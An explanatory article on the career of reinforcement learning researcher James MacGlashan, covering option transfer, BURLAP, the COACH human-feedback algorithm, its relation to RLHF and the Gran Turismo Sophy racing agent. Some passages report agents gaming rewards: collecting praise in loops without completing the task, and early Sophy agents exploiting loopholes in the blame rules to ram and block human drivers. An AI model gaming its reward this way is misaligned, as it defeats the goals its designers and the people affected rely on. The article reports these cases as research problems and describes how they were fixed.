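# The career and research of James MacGlashan

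## From UMBC and Brown to Cogitai and Sony AI

James MacGlashan is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns to act by trying things out and receiving rewards. He works at Sony AI, Sony's AI research arm. In August 2025 he was a Senior Staff Research Scientist on its Gaming and Interactive Agents team, according to an article about the company's RL researchers (Sony AI, 2025). His undated Sony AI profile, *James MacGlashan*, still lists an older title, senior research scientist.

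MacGlashan earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University, and then worked at Cogitai, a start-up that Sony bought in 2019. He helped create COACH, a 2017 algorithm that learns from a person's praise and criticism, and Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent that beat champion players of a driving game. He also co-wrote a 2016 paper on machine ethics and has argued about AI risk on his own website.

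### Reinforcement learning in one small example

MacGlashan came to reinforcement learning because he wanted to build systems that learn from interacting with the world and with people. In Sony AI's *Meet the Team #1* (2021), he said that much of machine learning is instead about making predictions from "a rigid dataset".

For example, a taxi might carry a passenger along a street of four cells, A, B, C and D, running from west to east. The taxi is the agent. Its state is the cell it is in, and its actions are to drive one cell east or west. The passenger wants to get out at D, so the reward function gives a reward of 10 for the move into D, which ends the task, and 0 for every other move. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each cell. The discount factor, here 0.9, slightly reduces a reward for each move of delay, so a short route is worth more than a long one. States, actions,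 the probabilities of moving between states, the reward function and the discount factor together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an RL task.

Suppose the policy is to drive east everywhere. The taxi collects 10 on its next move from C, so the value of C, written V(C), is 10. From B the same reward comes one move later, so V(B) is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and V(A) is 8.1. A second quantity, Q, is the value of taking one particular action and then returning to the policy. Driving west from B leads to A, so Q(B, west) is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is 1.71 less than V(B).

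Now take a novice taxi that tosses a coin at B and drives east everywhere else. Half the time it goes to C and half the time it wanders back to A, which gives two equations:

V(B) = ½ × 0.9 × 10 + ½ × 0.9 × V(A)

V(A) = 0.9 × V(B)

Solving them puts V(B) at about 7.56. Driving east from B still has a Q of 9, and driving west now has a Q of about 6.13. An action's advantage is its Q minus V, which is roughly +1.44 for east and −1.44 for west. A learner that keeps shifting probability towards actions with a positive advantage will end up always driving east. Because advantage depends on how the agent currently behaves, by then V(B) has risen to 9 and the advantage of driving east has fallen to zero, even though its Q is still 9.

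A real agent starts without a map, so it cannot write these equations down. Actor-critic methods get around this with two parts, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that keeps a running estimate of V for each state. After every move, the method adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the new cell and compares the sum with the estimate for the previous cell. If the sum is higher, the method raises the previous cell's estimate and the actor's likelihood of repeating the action. If it is lower, the method lowers both.

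All of this assumes that the taxi reaches D at least once. On four cells, wandering at random gets it there quickly. In a large world it can take an enormous number of attempts, and Harm van Seijen, a colleague of MacGlashan's at Sony, points out that most RL agents still explore more or less at random. MacGlashan's doctoral work was about how an agent that has learned one street can avoid repeating that exploration on a slightly different one.

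### UMBC and the transfer of learned behaviour

MacGlashan earned his bachelor's degree in computer science at UMBC in 2007 and stayed for his doctorate. His main collaborator there was Marie desJardins, who directed UMBC's laboratory for multi-agent systems, planning and learning and had done her doctorate under Stuart Russell at Berkeley. In her CV, desJardins (2021) lists him as her undergraduate student on their first joint paper, from January 2007, about an interactive visual tool for sorting data into clusters. She co-authored every paper from 2007 to 2012 on his publication list hosted by Brown University.

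Those papers covered varied subjects at first. After the clustering work, he wrote one with Kiri Wagstaff on limiting the cost of the features a classifier uses, and another on a game-playing system for teaching computer science. His first RL paper, for a 2009 workshop, was on learning skills in a hierarchy, and he also presented versions of it at two doctoral consortia. His *Curriculum Vitae* on Brown University's site lists three autumns of teaching introductory courses at UMBC in the same period, and two iPhone games of his own.

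He defended his dissertation, "Multi-Source Option-Based Policy Transfer", in January 2013 and received the degree that May. An "option" in the title is a stretch of behaviour that an agent can select as though it were a single action. It consists of the states in which it may start, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, "drive to the station" could be an option for a taxi. Once the taxi selects it, the taxi follows the stored policy at every turn and doesn't make a new decision until it arrives.

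An agent can use options to carry behaviour from an old task (the source) into a new one (the target). The agent first learns a policy in the source task and stores it as an option. A mapping then matches each situation in the target task to one in the source. When the agent selects the option in the target task, it looks up the matching source situation, takes the action that the old policy prescribes there, and repeats until the option ends. The ordinary one-step actions remain available, and the agent learns a Q-value for the option just as it does for them, so it can drop an option that turns out to be useless. With several source tasks, the agent has several stored policies to choose among, hence "multi-source" in the title. A misleading option can waste so much of the agent's time that it would have done better to start from scratch.

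MacGlashan's method, Transfer Options, could produce options for a new kind of task only if someone already knew the mapping between the old task and the new one. PolicyBlocks, an older method that Pickett and Barto published in 2002, avoided the problem by staying within one kind of task. In 2015 a group at UMBC, with MacGlashan as a co-author from Brown, found a way to construct the mapping automatically and called it Portable Option Discovery. The two lead authors, Nicholay Topin and Nicholas Haltmeyer, were undergraduates.

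Their method needs tasks written as object-oriented MDPs. In this format, which Michael Littman helped to introduce in 2008, a state is a collection of objects with attributes, such as a taxi and two passengers that each have a position. As Topin, Haltmeyer and colleagues explain in *Discovering Portable Options through Automated Mapping*, the program turns a policy for one task into a policy for another by adding or removing objects. At each step it scores the candidate objects and picks the one that matters least to the policy's behaviour, so that the new policy stays as close as possible to the original.

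The group tested the idea on two small problems. In Taxi World, an agent on a grid with walls collects passengers and drops them at a goal cell. In Block Dude, the agent has to reach an exit over floors of different heights, moving blocks to climb on. The group compared automatic mapping with Q-learning, a standard method that learned each task from scratch, and with options transferred through randomly chosen mappings. Automatic mapping beat both. The Block Dude result is more informative because random mappings did only slightly better than Q-learning there. This suggests that most of the gain came from matching the old situation to the new one correctly, rather than from simply having old behaviours to reuse.

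Both problems are tiny by present standards, and the method stored a separate number for every pair of state and action. Topin and colleagues called this a significant limitation for very large or continuous worlds. They named function approximation, in which an agent estimates the value of a state from similar states, as the next step.

### Brown: BURLAP and commands in English

MacGlashan was a postdoctoral researcher at Brown from March 2013 to March 2016, and an adjunct research professor there afterwards. The RL researcher he worked with most at Brown was Littman. They had already written a 2012 paper on interpreting natural language instructions with desJardins and Smaranda Muresan. Littman, desJardins and Muresan also shared the National Science Foundation project that funded the work on portable options. At Brown, MacGlashan also wrote about planning, robots and Minecraft with a new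 collaborator, the roboticist Stefanie Tellex.

MacGlashan's most widely used work from these years was probably BURLAP, the Brown-UMBC Reinforcement Learning and Planning library, an open-source Java library he created. It supplied test problems, algorithms for comparison and plotting tools, which researchers would otherwise have had to write before trying an idea in RL. Its algorithms included classic search, which plans ahead with a known model, methods that estimate values from experience, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. It covered problems with one agent or several.

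*BURLAP* used the same object-oriented representation as the portable-options work, and Brown University's page on it describes support for discrete, continuous and relational worlds built this way. In the taxi problem, for example, a designer can add a second passenger by adding one more object, and a rule such as "a taxi can pick up a passenger in its own cell" applies to the new passenger without any change.

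Students did some of the work on BURLAP. A 2013 class at Brown assigned groups to replicate published results, which would also extend the library and prepare it for "a more public release", according to Brown University's *Project Groups* page. Brown's RL course used BURLAP in 2015, and a George Mason University course still pointed students to it in spring 2019 for an assignment on solving MDPs. Sony AI's profile of MacGlashan describes BURLAP as among the largest early attempts at an open-source RL library. That is his employer's judgement, but the library's use at a second university six years after the Brown class lends it some weight.

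Two offshoots connected BURLAP to robots and to Minecraft. Java Rosbridge let Java programs control robots that run ROS, a common robot operating system. BurlapCraft, a Minecraft mod he made with Tellex, Krishna Aluru and John Oberlin, translated the game into states and actions so that any planning or learning algorithm in BURLAP could control the player.

The research on language began with that 2012 paper and continued in a 2014 technical report. It led to "Grounding English commands to reward functions", which MacGlashan presented with eight co-authors at the 2015 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. The conference accepted 27 per cent of submissions. AAAI, a leading general AI conference, later picked the paper for an invited session on robotics.

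The title contains the main idea, which is to translate a command into a reward function. A command like "take the passenger to the station" could instead be translated into a list of movements, such as two cells north, one cell east, stop, but the list fails as soon as someone moves a wall or the taxi starts from a different corner. A reward function gives the machine the goal by rewarding any state in which the passenger is at the station, and a planner works out the route from wherever the taxi is. Translating into a goal is more forgiving than translating into movements, but a mistranslation matters more because the planner will pursue the wrong goal as competently as the right one.

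Another 2015 paper, "Between Imitation and Intention Learning," which he wrote with Littman alone, concerns a related choice. A machine watching a person can copy the actions it sees, or infer what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that. He also worked with Robert Loftin, Bei Peng, David Roberts, Matthew Taylor and Littman on a series of studies of how people reward and punish a learning agent. This group, joined by Mark Ho and Guan Wang, produced COACH.

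### Cogitai and continual learning

Mark Ring, Peter Stone and Satinder Singh Baveja founded Cogitai in September 2015. Ring became chief executive. Stone, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was president and chief operating officer, and Singh, a professor at the University of Michigan, was chief scientist.

The company worked on continual learning, which Ring had explored in his 1994 dissertation. In the usual RL experiment, researchers train an agent on one task, measure the result and stop. Ring wanted to know what single algorithm would let an agent keep learning indefinitely without further help. He hoped the agent would build complicated skills from simpler ones it had already learned. Options are one form such skills can take, and MacGlashan had spent his doctorate on reusing them, so he was an obvious fit.

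Sony announced an investment in Cogitai on 17 May 2016, without disclosing the amount. The two companies planned to develop deep reinforcement learning, which combines RL with large neural networks, and Sony (2016) described building systems that learn continually from experience as the next challenge for AI. In Cogitai's announcement (Cogitai, 2016), Singh spoke of systems that would learn how the world works much as children do, and Ring said the team saw "a path toward this dream". Stone said the company was concerned about the ethical implications of its technology and would take "a safety-first path".

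There is no record of when MacGlashan joined Cogitai. Neither his Brown CV, which ends with the adjunct post of March 2016, nor his Sony profile mentions the company. A January 2017 paper gives Cogitai as his affiliation, so he joined between those dates, most likely in the second half of 2016, since Cogitai said in the May announcement that it would "now begin hiring aggressively". Dates for this small firm are generally uncertain. It announced the arrival of Peter Wurman, its vice president of engineering and a co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems, in January 2017 (Cogitai), but Wurman recalls joining in 2015 in Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2025).

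In February 2019, Cogitai launched Continua, an online service that businesses could use to turn a process, a software bot or a robot into a system that learned from its own actions, Robotics and Automation News reported. The product was more modest than a machine that learns like a child, and its suggested uses included building management, web marketing and video games.

### Sony AI

Sony bought the company the same year, according to Slice of MIT's *Outmaneuvering Gran Turismo Drivers with AI*, an alumni profile of Wurman. In November 2019 Sony (2019) announced the creation of Sony AI, with Hiroaki Kitano as its global head and Stone in charge of the American site. In Carlson's *UT professor to lead new Sony AI division*, Stone said he would have about 13 researchers, scattered around the country at first, and spoke of "the team that will become Sony AI U.S." That phrase describes a group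 that already existed. It was probably Cogitai's research staff, since Stone had been Cogitai's president until 2019 and Wurman also moved from Cogitai to Sony AI.

The date of MacGlashan's own transfer is also unpublished, but he presumably moved with the others in 2019 or 2020. By 2021 he had published a paper with Stone, Wurman and Piyush Khandelwal on making a type of neural network for time series run fast enough for real-time use. In an interview that October, Sony AI introduced him as a senior research scientist in Rhode Island, the state where Brown is, which fits Stone's description of a scattered team. He was working on the company's game AI project, which produced Gran Turismo Sophy.

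He was promoted to Senior Staff Research Scientist sometime between that interview and August 2025. Wurman leads the gaming group, and Stone has been Sony AI's chief scientist since 2024, so MacGlashan still works with two of the people who ran Cogitai. He counts himself and his colleagues "among the last generation of RL researchers prior to the deep RL revolution", and his complaint about the field is that RL algorithms break too easily during training.

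## Teaching agents with praise and criticism

Much of MacGlashan's research at Brown concerned agents that learn from a person instead of a programmed reward function. The person watches the agent and presses one button for "good" and another for "bad". The simplest way to use those presses is to treat them as rewards and let a standard RL algorithm maximise their total. But the agent can then learn to collect praise without completing the task.

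Suppose a trainer gives the taxi on the four-cell street +1 for every move east and no feedback for moves west. From B, driving straight to D earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and ends the task. Shuttling between B and C forever earns +1 on every second move, or about 5.3 after discounting, so an agent that maximises this total will never deliver its passenger. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, that earlier work had often run into this problem.

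### TAMER and SABL

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone proposed a solution in 2008, long before Stone and MacGlashan worked together. Their system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the feedback a trainer would give for each action in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future praise, so it gains nothing by driving in circles. The trainer has to look ahead instead and praise an action for where it leads.

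People also take a moment to react, so a button press may be a response to any of several recent actions. TAMER splits the credit among those actions according to how likely each is to have prompted it, as Poole and Lee (2021) explain in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of the field.

In 2014 and 2015, MacGlashan worked with Robert Loftin and others on SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), an algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer has in mind. It also estimates how often the trainer gives praise or criticism, which lets it learn from silence. For example, a trainer might praise 80 per cent of correct actions, criticise 10 per cent of wrong ones and otherwise stay silent. Silence would then follow 20 per cent of correct actions and 90 per cent of wrong ones, making it 4.5 times as likely after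 a mistake. With a trainer who often criticises mistakes but rarely praises, silence would suggest that the action was right.

TAMER and SABL share the assumption that feedback on an action depends only on the action and the situation. If the taxi drives east from B, the trainer should react the same way whether it has been driving well or badly until then. MacGlashan and his colleagues suspected that people don't give feedback this way.

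### The virtual-dog experiment

In earlier studies, trainers gave less and less feedback as training went on. They may have been responding to the agent's improvement or getting tired. To separate the two explanations, MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog.

The dog had to walk across a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples of all three. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at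 zero.

Each participant watched three walks. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, whatever feedback it received. On the first two walks it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. On the third walk every dog behaved in the "alright" way, so all participants judged the same first step at the same point in the session.

The mean feedback for that step was 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The medians were 24, −23.5 and −18. People praised a mediocre step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise, which the researchers call policy-dependent feedback. Fatigue can't explain the difference, because all the groups had watched the same number of walks.

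The result does not fit neatly with the theory they based on it. If people judged only improvement, a dog that performed as well as before should have received a score near zero. Instead it received the lowest mean of the three, although the difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant. Participants seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with its past behaviour.

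### How COACH works

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats a trainer's feedback on an action as an estimate of its advantage, Q minus V. Suppose an agent has three possible actions with Q-values of 0, 5 and 10. A poor learner nearly always picks the worst one, so V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. A good learner nearly always picks the best, so V is about 10 and the middle action has an advantage of about −5. A trainer whose feedback matches the advantage will praise the middle action early in training and criticise it later, much as people did with the dog. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers do this deliberately. Animal trainers also give bigger rewards for bigger improvements and taper off praise once a behaviour is established, and feedback based on the advantage follows both patterns.

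An ordinary actor-critic method spends much of its effort estimating the advantage. COACH removes the critic and puts the person in its place. After each action it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, written θ, as follows:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

In this rule, f is the feedback, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and α is a small number that sets how fast the agent learns. ∇ stands for the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the probability keeps common actions from gaining an advantage just because the agent tries them more often.

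If the feedback equals the advantage, the average change in a given state is proportional to the sum of (Q − V) × ∇π over all actions. The V term cancels because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The remaining sum is the policy gradient, which Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in 1999 is the direction that increases expected reward fastest. COACH therefore converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve. The guarantee holds only for a trainer whose feedback matches the advantage on average. Real trainers have to guess the policy from what the agent does.

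The version for live training needs two additions. Trainers comment on only a few of an agent's actions, so COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades with time:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Feedback then changes θ by α × f × e, which spreads the feedback over everything in the record. The number λ sets how fast the record fades. At λ = 0.95, an action from 20 steps ago counts about 36 per cent as much as the latest one. At λ = 0.9999, an action from 1,000 steps ago still counts 90 per cent as much. COACH can keep several of these records at once, so a trainer can comment on the last moment or on a long stretch of behaviour.

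The other addition deals with reaction time. People give feedback roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are responding to, so COACH adds actions to the trace only after a fixed delay. A button press then applies to what the agent was doing when the trainer decided to press.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot

The version of the paper published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, includes an experiment that is not in the January 2017 preprint. An agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to reach a goal worth +5 while avoiding a row of cells worth −1 each. MacGlashan and colleagues simulated three kinds of trainer and ran each combination of trainer and algorithm 99 times.

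| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task's own rewards | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Extra +1 for each correct action | Did badly because of reward cycles | Narrowly the best | Good |
| Advantage of the current policy | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

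Unsurprisingly, each algorithm performed best with the kind of feedback its designers had assumed. More usefully, COACH worked with all three kinds once it had a suitable trace. How much its win in the bottom row matters depends on whether real people give feedback like that, which the simulation can't show.

The researchers also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to send feedback of +1, −1 or +4. The +4 button used the slow-fading trace, so it rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the previous half-minute.

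COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In the first three, the robot followed a pink ball, hid from it, and approached it when far away but backed off when near. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately taught it to do the same with a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressing +4 when it arrived. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without being led.

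TAMER learned the three ball behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. It tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still whenever the ball was in view. When the trainer later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot immediately drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so one small reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely, and a lack of feedback has no effect.

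The experiment is good evidence that COACH can work on a real robot, but weak evidence that it is better than TAMER in general. The results are qualitative, with no success rates over repeated trials. The trainer was a co-author who deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH is designed for. The researchers also hand-designed the image features the robot used to recognise the ball and cylinder.

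*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which removed the need for hand-designed features by replacing COACH's simple policy with a neural network that worked from raw images in Minecraft. MacGlashan was not an author, though Michael Littman was. The agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, each within 10 to 15 minutes and from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. The original COACH did badly at both tasks and sometimes got stuck repeating a single action. Two of the authors again served as the trainers, and they slowed the game down to give themselves time to react.

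### The missing discount factor

Littman also co-wrote the main theoretical criticism of COACH. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) observed that the update rule contains no discount factor. COACH therefore gives later rewards the same weight as immediate ones, even in tasks where later rewards are worth less.

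Their example has five states in a row, with the agent starting in the middle. Going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10. Going right brings 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 10, so the agent should go right. Left is better only when the discount factor is above 0.6. But if the trainer passes on each reward as it comes, COACH with a trace that doesn't fade counts 14 for left and 10 for right, so the agent goes left.

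Their fix, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), multiplies each update by the discount factor once for every step since the episode began, and lets the trace accumulate without fading. They proved that E-COACH converges when the feedback is the task's rewards, a simple right-or-wrong signal, or the advantage.

The criticism is correct but narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. Shah and colleagues write in the abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but in the body of the paper they accept that it should converge under advantage feedback, the case MacGlashan designed it for. An advantage already includes discounted future rewards, so a trainer who used it in the five-state example would discourage going left. Setting λ to 0.5 would also give the right answer there, although Shah and colleagues point out that λ can't correct the weight COACH gives to states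 reached late in an episode. They also cite behavioural evidence that people don't usually give feedback as one-step rewards.

E-COACH has its own drawback on a robot that runs continuously, because its updates shrink with each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, they fall to less than 0.01 per cent of their original size after 1,000 steps, which the TurtleBot took in 33 seconds.

### Was COACH an early form of RLHF?

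Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now best known for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. In Sony AI's 2025 article about its RL researchers, Stone called TAMER the first RLHF system and COACH a variant that came "shortly thereafter", although COACH came nine years later. He said their methods for using human preferences as a reward signal had turned out to be "perfectly suited" to language models. Stone supervised Knox's doctorate and works with MacGlashan, so he has an interest in these claims.

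In the broad sense he is right, since both systems trained agents by RL on human judgements. The details fit TAMER much better than COACH. In the standard form of RLHF, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 is

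e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of winning. Finally, an RL algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

COACH differs from RLHF at each of these steps. Its trainer judges a single action while the agent is running, rather than comparing two alternatives. COACH has no reward model, so each judgement changes the policy directly. Learning stops when the trainer leaves, whereas a reward model can score millions of new answers without anyone present. COACH was meant to avoid treating feedback as a reward to maximise, and it uses the trainer's feedback as the advantage. Many RLHF systems also compute an advantage in the final step, but they derive it from the reward model's scores.

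TAMER learns a model of human feedback, which makes it a plausible ancestor of modern RLHF. The link between them is a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which Arumugam and colleagues describe as inspired by TAMER. It learned a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. COACH appeared the same year and is better seen as a relative of modern RLHF than as its forerunner.

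Comparing two answers also avoids much of the problem that the dog experiment exposed. In the example with Q-values of 0, 5 and 10, a poor learner's trainer scores the middle action +5 and the worst one 0, while a good learner's trainer scores them −5 and −10. The scores change, but the gap between them is 5 both times because V cancels out when both actions start from the same state. A labeller whose standards rise as a language model improves can therefore still prefer the same answer.

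### Recent evidence on policy-dependent feedback

Work on live feedback suggests that MacGlashan's group found a real problem. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed scores from 50 people who had each guided agents in three games. They found that the same person gave similar behaviour very different scores during a session. Ji and Chen think that people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect results. Their data fit that explanation, but inattention could produce much the same variation. Unlike the dog experiment, their study also didn't hold the judged behaviour fixed.

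To deal with people's shifting standards, Ji and Chen turn scores into comparisons. They compare only clips from the same five seconds or so, when a person's standards have had little time to change, and treat small differences as ties. This filters out the shifts that COACH uses as information about improvement. When Ji and Chen also pooled many people's judgements, their agents did better in the harder games than agents trained on expert-designed rewards.

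The issue remains even when people compare unfinished behaviours, because the value of each depends on what the agent does next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference could go over the edge if it drives imperfectly.

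Researchers including Knox gave people different impressions of an agent's abilities and found that this significantly changed their preferences. Their study is the closest recent parallel to the dog experiment. The researchers' model of a labeller uses an advantage, as COACH does, but calculates it for the policy the labeller believes the agent will follow after training. In simulations, labellers who assumed a perfect agent often produced worse results than those with realistic expectations.

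Other researchers have changed what RLHF assumes about the judgements it learns from, starting with regret, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) showed that if people judge by regret, a standard reward model learns the advantage under a perfect policy, which developers then use as though it were a reward. The middle action in the earlier example scores −5 by that measure, no matter how the agent has been behaving. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF often goes wrong because it assumes that a perfect policy produced the behaviour people judge. Their method accounts for the actual policy instead, and it improved results on simulated control tasks.

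*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this approach to language models and justifies it by how people imagine what could have happened instead. COACH now appears mostly in surveys and comparisons, but its central idea has lasted. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends that idea beyond human trainers, arguing that any signal defined relative to a learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

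## Gran Turismo Sophy and the design of racing agents

Gran Turismo Sophy is an RL agent that races cars in Gran Turismo, a PlayStation driving simulator developed by Polyphony Digital. Sony AI began the project in 2020 to beat the game's best human players.

A fast driver keeps the tyres at the limit of their grip, where a small error can send the car off the track. In a race, the driver must also handle opponents inches away and follow a code of fair driving that nobody has written down exactly. Judges called stewards watch each incident and decide who was to blame and whether to penalise the contact. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained an agent to drive at the limit of grip and race fairly against close opponents. MacGlashan is the fourth of the paper's 27 authors.

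### How Sophy learned to drive

Sophy receives its inputs as numbers rather than screen images. Ten times a second it gets its speed, its acceleration, and the load and slip of each tyre. A map supplies roughly the next six seconds of road, as 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line. One list gives the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars ahead, and another gives the same for those behind. Sophy outputs two numbers, one for the throttle or brake and one for the steering.

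Sophy learned with QR-SAC, an extension of soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a small reward for varied actions so that the agent keeps exploring. The team made two main changes to SAC. The critic learns from the rewards of the next seven steps, or 0.7 seconds of driving, before relying on its own estimate of later rewards. It also predicts a spread of possible outcomes, using 32 numbers instead of a single average. An overtaking move that gains 10 points nine times in ten and otherwise loses 50 has the same average as a move that always gains 4, but the new critic can distinguish them. Without the second change, Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap on the Lago Maggiore track.

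The team trained Sophy on 10 to 20 PlayStations at a time, each running up to 20 cars. Within a day or two, Sophy was faster than 95 per cent of the human players in a reference set. It then trained for at least nine more days to take the last tenths of a second off its lap times, driving for over 45,000 hours in total.

Racing other cars was harder to practise. To overtake using a slipstream, the pocket of reduced drag behind another car, Sophy needs an opponent in the right place on a long straight, which may never happen in a given race. The team called this the exposure problem. A retired Gran Turismo competitor helped them pick out the critical situations on each track, and they started practice runs from random variations of these. They also stored data from each kind of situation separately and trained Sophy on fixed proportions of each, because it otherwise forgot some skills while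 practising others.

The reward was a weighted sum of up to eight components, with weights that the team tuned by hand:

| Component | What Sophy gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off course × speed squared |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall × speed squared |
| Tyre-slip penalty | A cost when tyres slid away from the direction they pointed |
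| Passing bonus | Metres gained on nearby opponents, minus metres lost |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed cost for any contact, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | A cost for hitting a car in front, growing with the square of the speed difference |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | An extra fixed cost for contact that was probably Sophy's fault |

Sophy earns a bonus for passing a car and loses it for dropping back behind that car. This prevents the positive reward cycles that caused problems in earlier work on human feedback. Otherwise, Sophy could keep collecting the bonus by passing the same car over and over.

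### The time trials and the two races

On 2 July 2021, three leading drivers tried to beat Sophy's lap times, with a "ghost" of its car on the track for them to follow. All three failed:

| Track | Human driver | Best human time (s) | Sophy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 |

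The margin at Maggiore was thin. After studying Sophy's line, Gallo later lapped in 114.181 seconds, faster than Sophy had in the event.

Four Sophy cars also raced a team of four top Japanese players on the same tracks. First place earned 10 points and last place 1, with double points at Sarthe. The human team won 86–70, although Sophy set the fastest lap in all three races and won two of them, according to Gran Turismo's official timeline. Sophy's developers then enlarged the neural network, changed the training and improved the practice opponents. In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy took first and second place in every race and won 104–52. At Sarthe, one of its cars dropped to last place after a collision in the first chicane but still won the race.

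Sophy had some advantages over its human opponents. It reacted in about 25 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for a professional athlete, and it could track cars behind it as easily as cars in front. But the human drivers, unlike Sophy, could change gear and adjust traction control. When Wurman and colleagues retrained Sophy with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, it still set superhuman lap times at Maggiore. Quick reactions therefore don't explain its speed when driving alone, but the team reported no such test for racing in traffic.

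Strategy remained a weakness. Sophy overtook at the first opportunity, even when that left its rival enough of the straight to pass it back.

### Sportsmanship as a reward problem

The game signalled to Sophy when it had touched another car, but not who was to blame. In Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), MacGlashan, Patrick MacAlpine and Alisa Devlic explain how the team dealt with this.

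The first agents lost reward for every collision, and they drove timidly, braking near other cars and giving way when someone approached. When the team made the penalty very large as a demonstration, the agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove on alone. This was a sensible response to the reward, since the agent was penalized as much for collisions other drivers caused as for its own.

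The team tried to fix this by penalising only the collisions that Sophy caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled examples, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version of the rules had loopholes that let the agent hit cars without a penalty. Just over a week before the July event, agents trained with these rules shoved Polyphony's drivers aside and blocked them aggressively. The drivers said stewards would disqualify such agents.

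The team combined the two approaches. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes. Larger penalties for rear-end and unsporting collisions covered clear misconduct, so the general penalty could stay small enough not to make Sophy too cautious. In the July event, Sophy's cars received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human drivers received one penalty.

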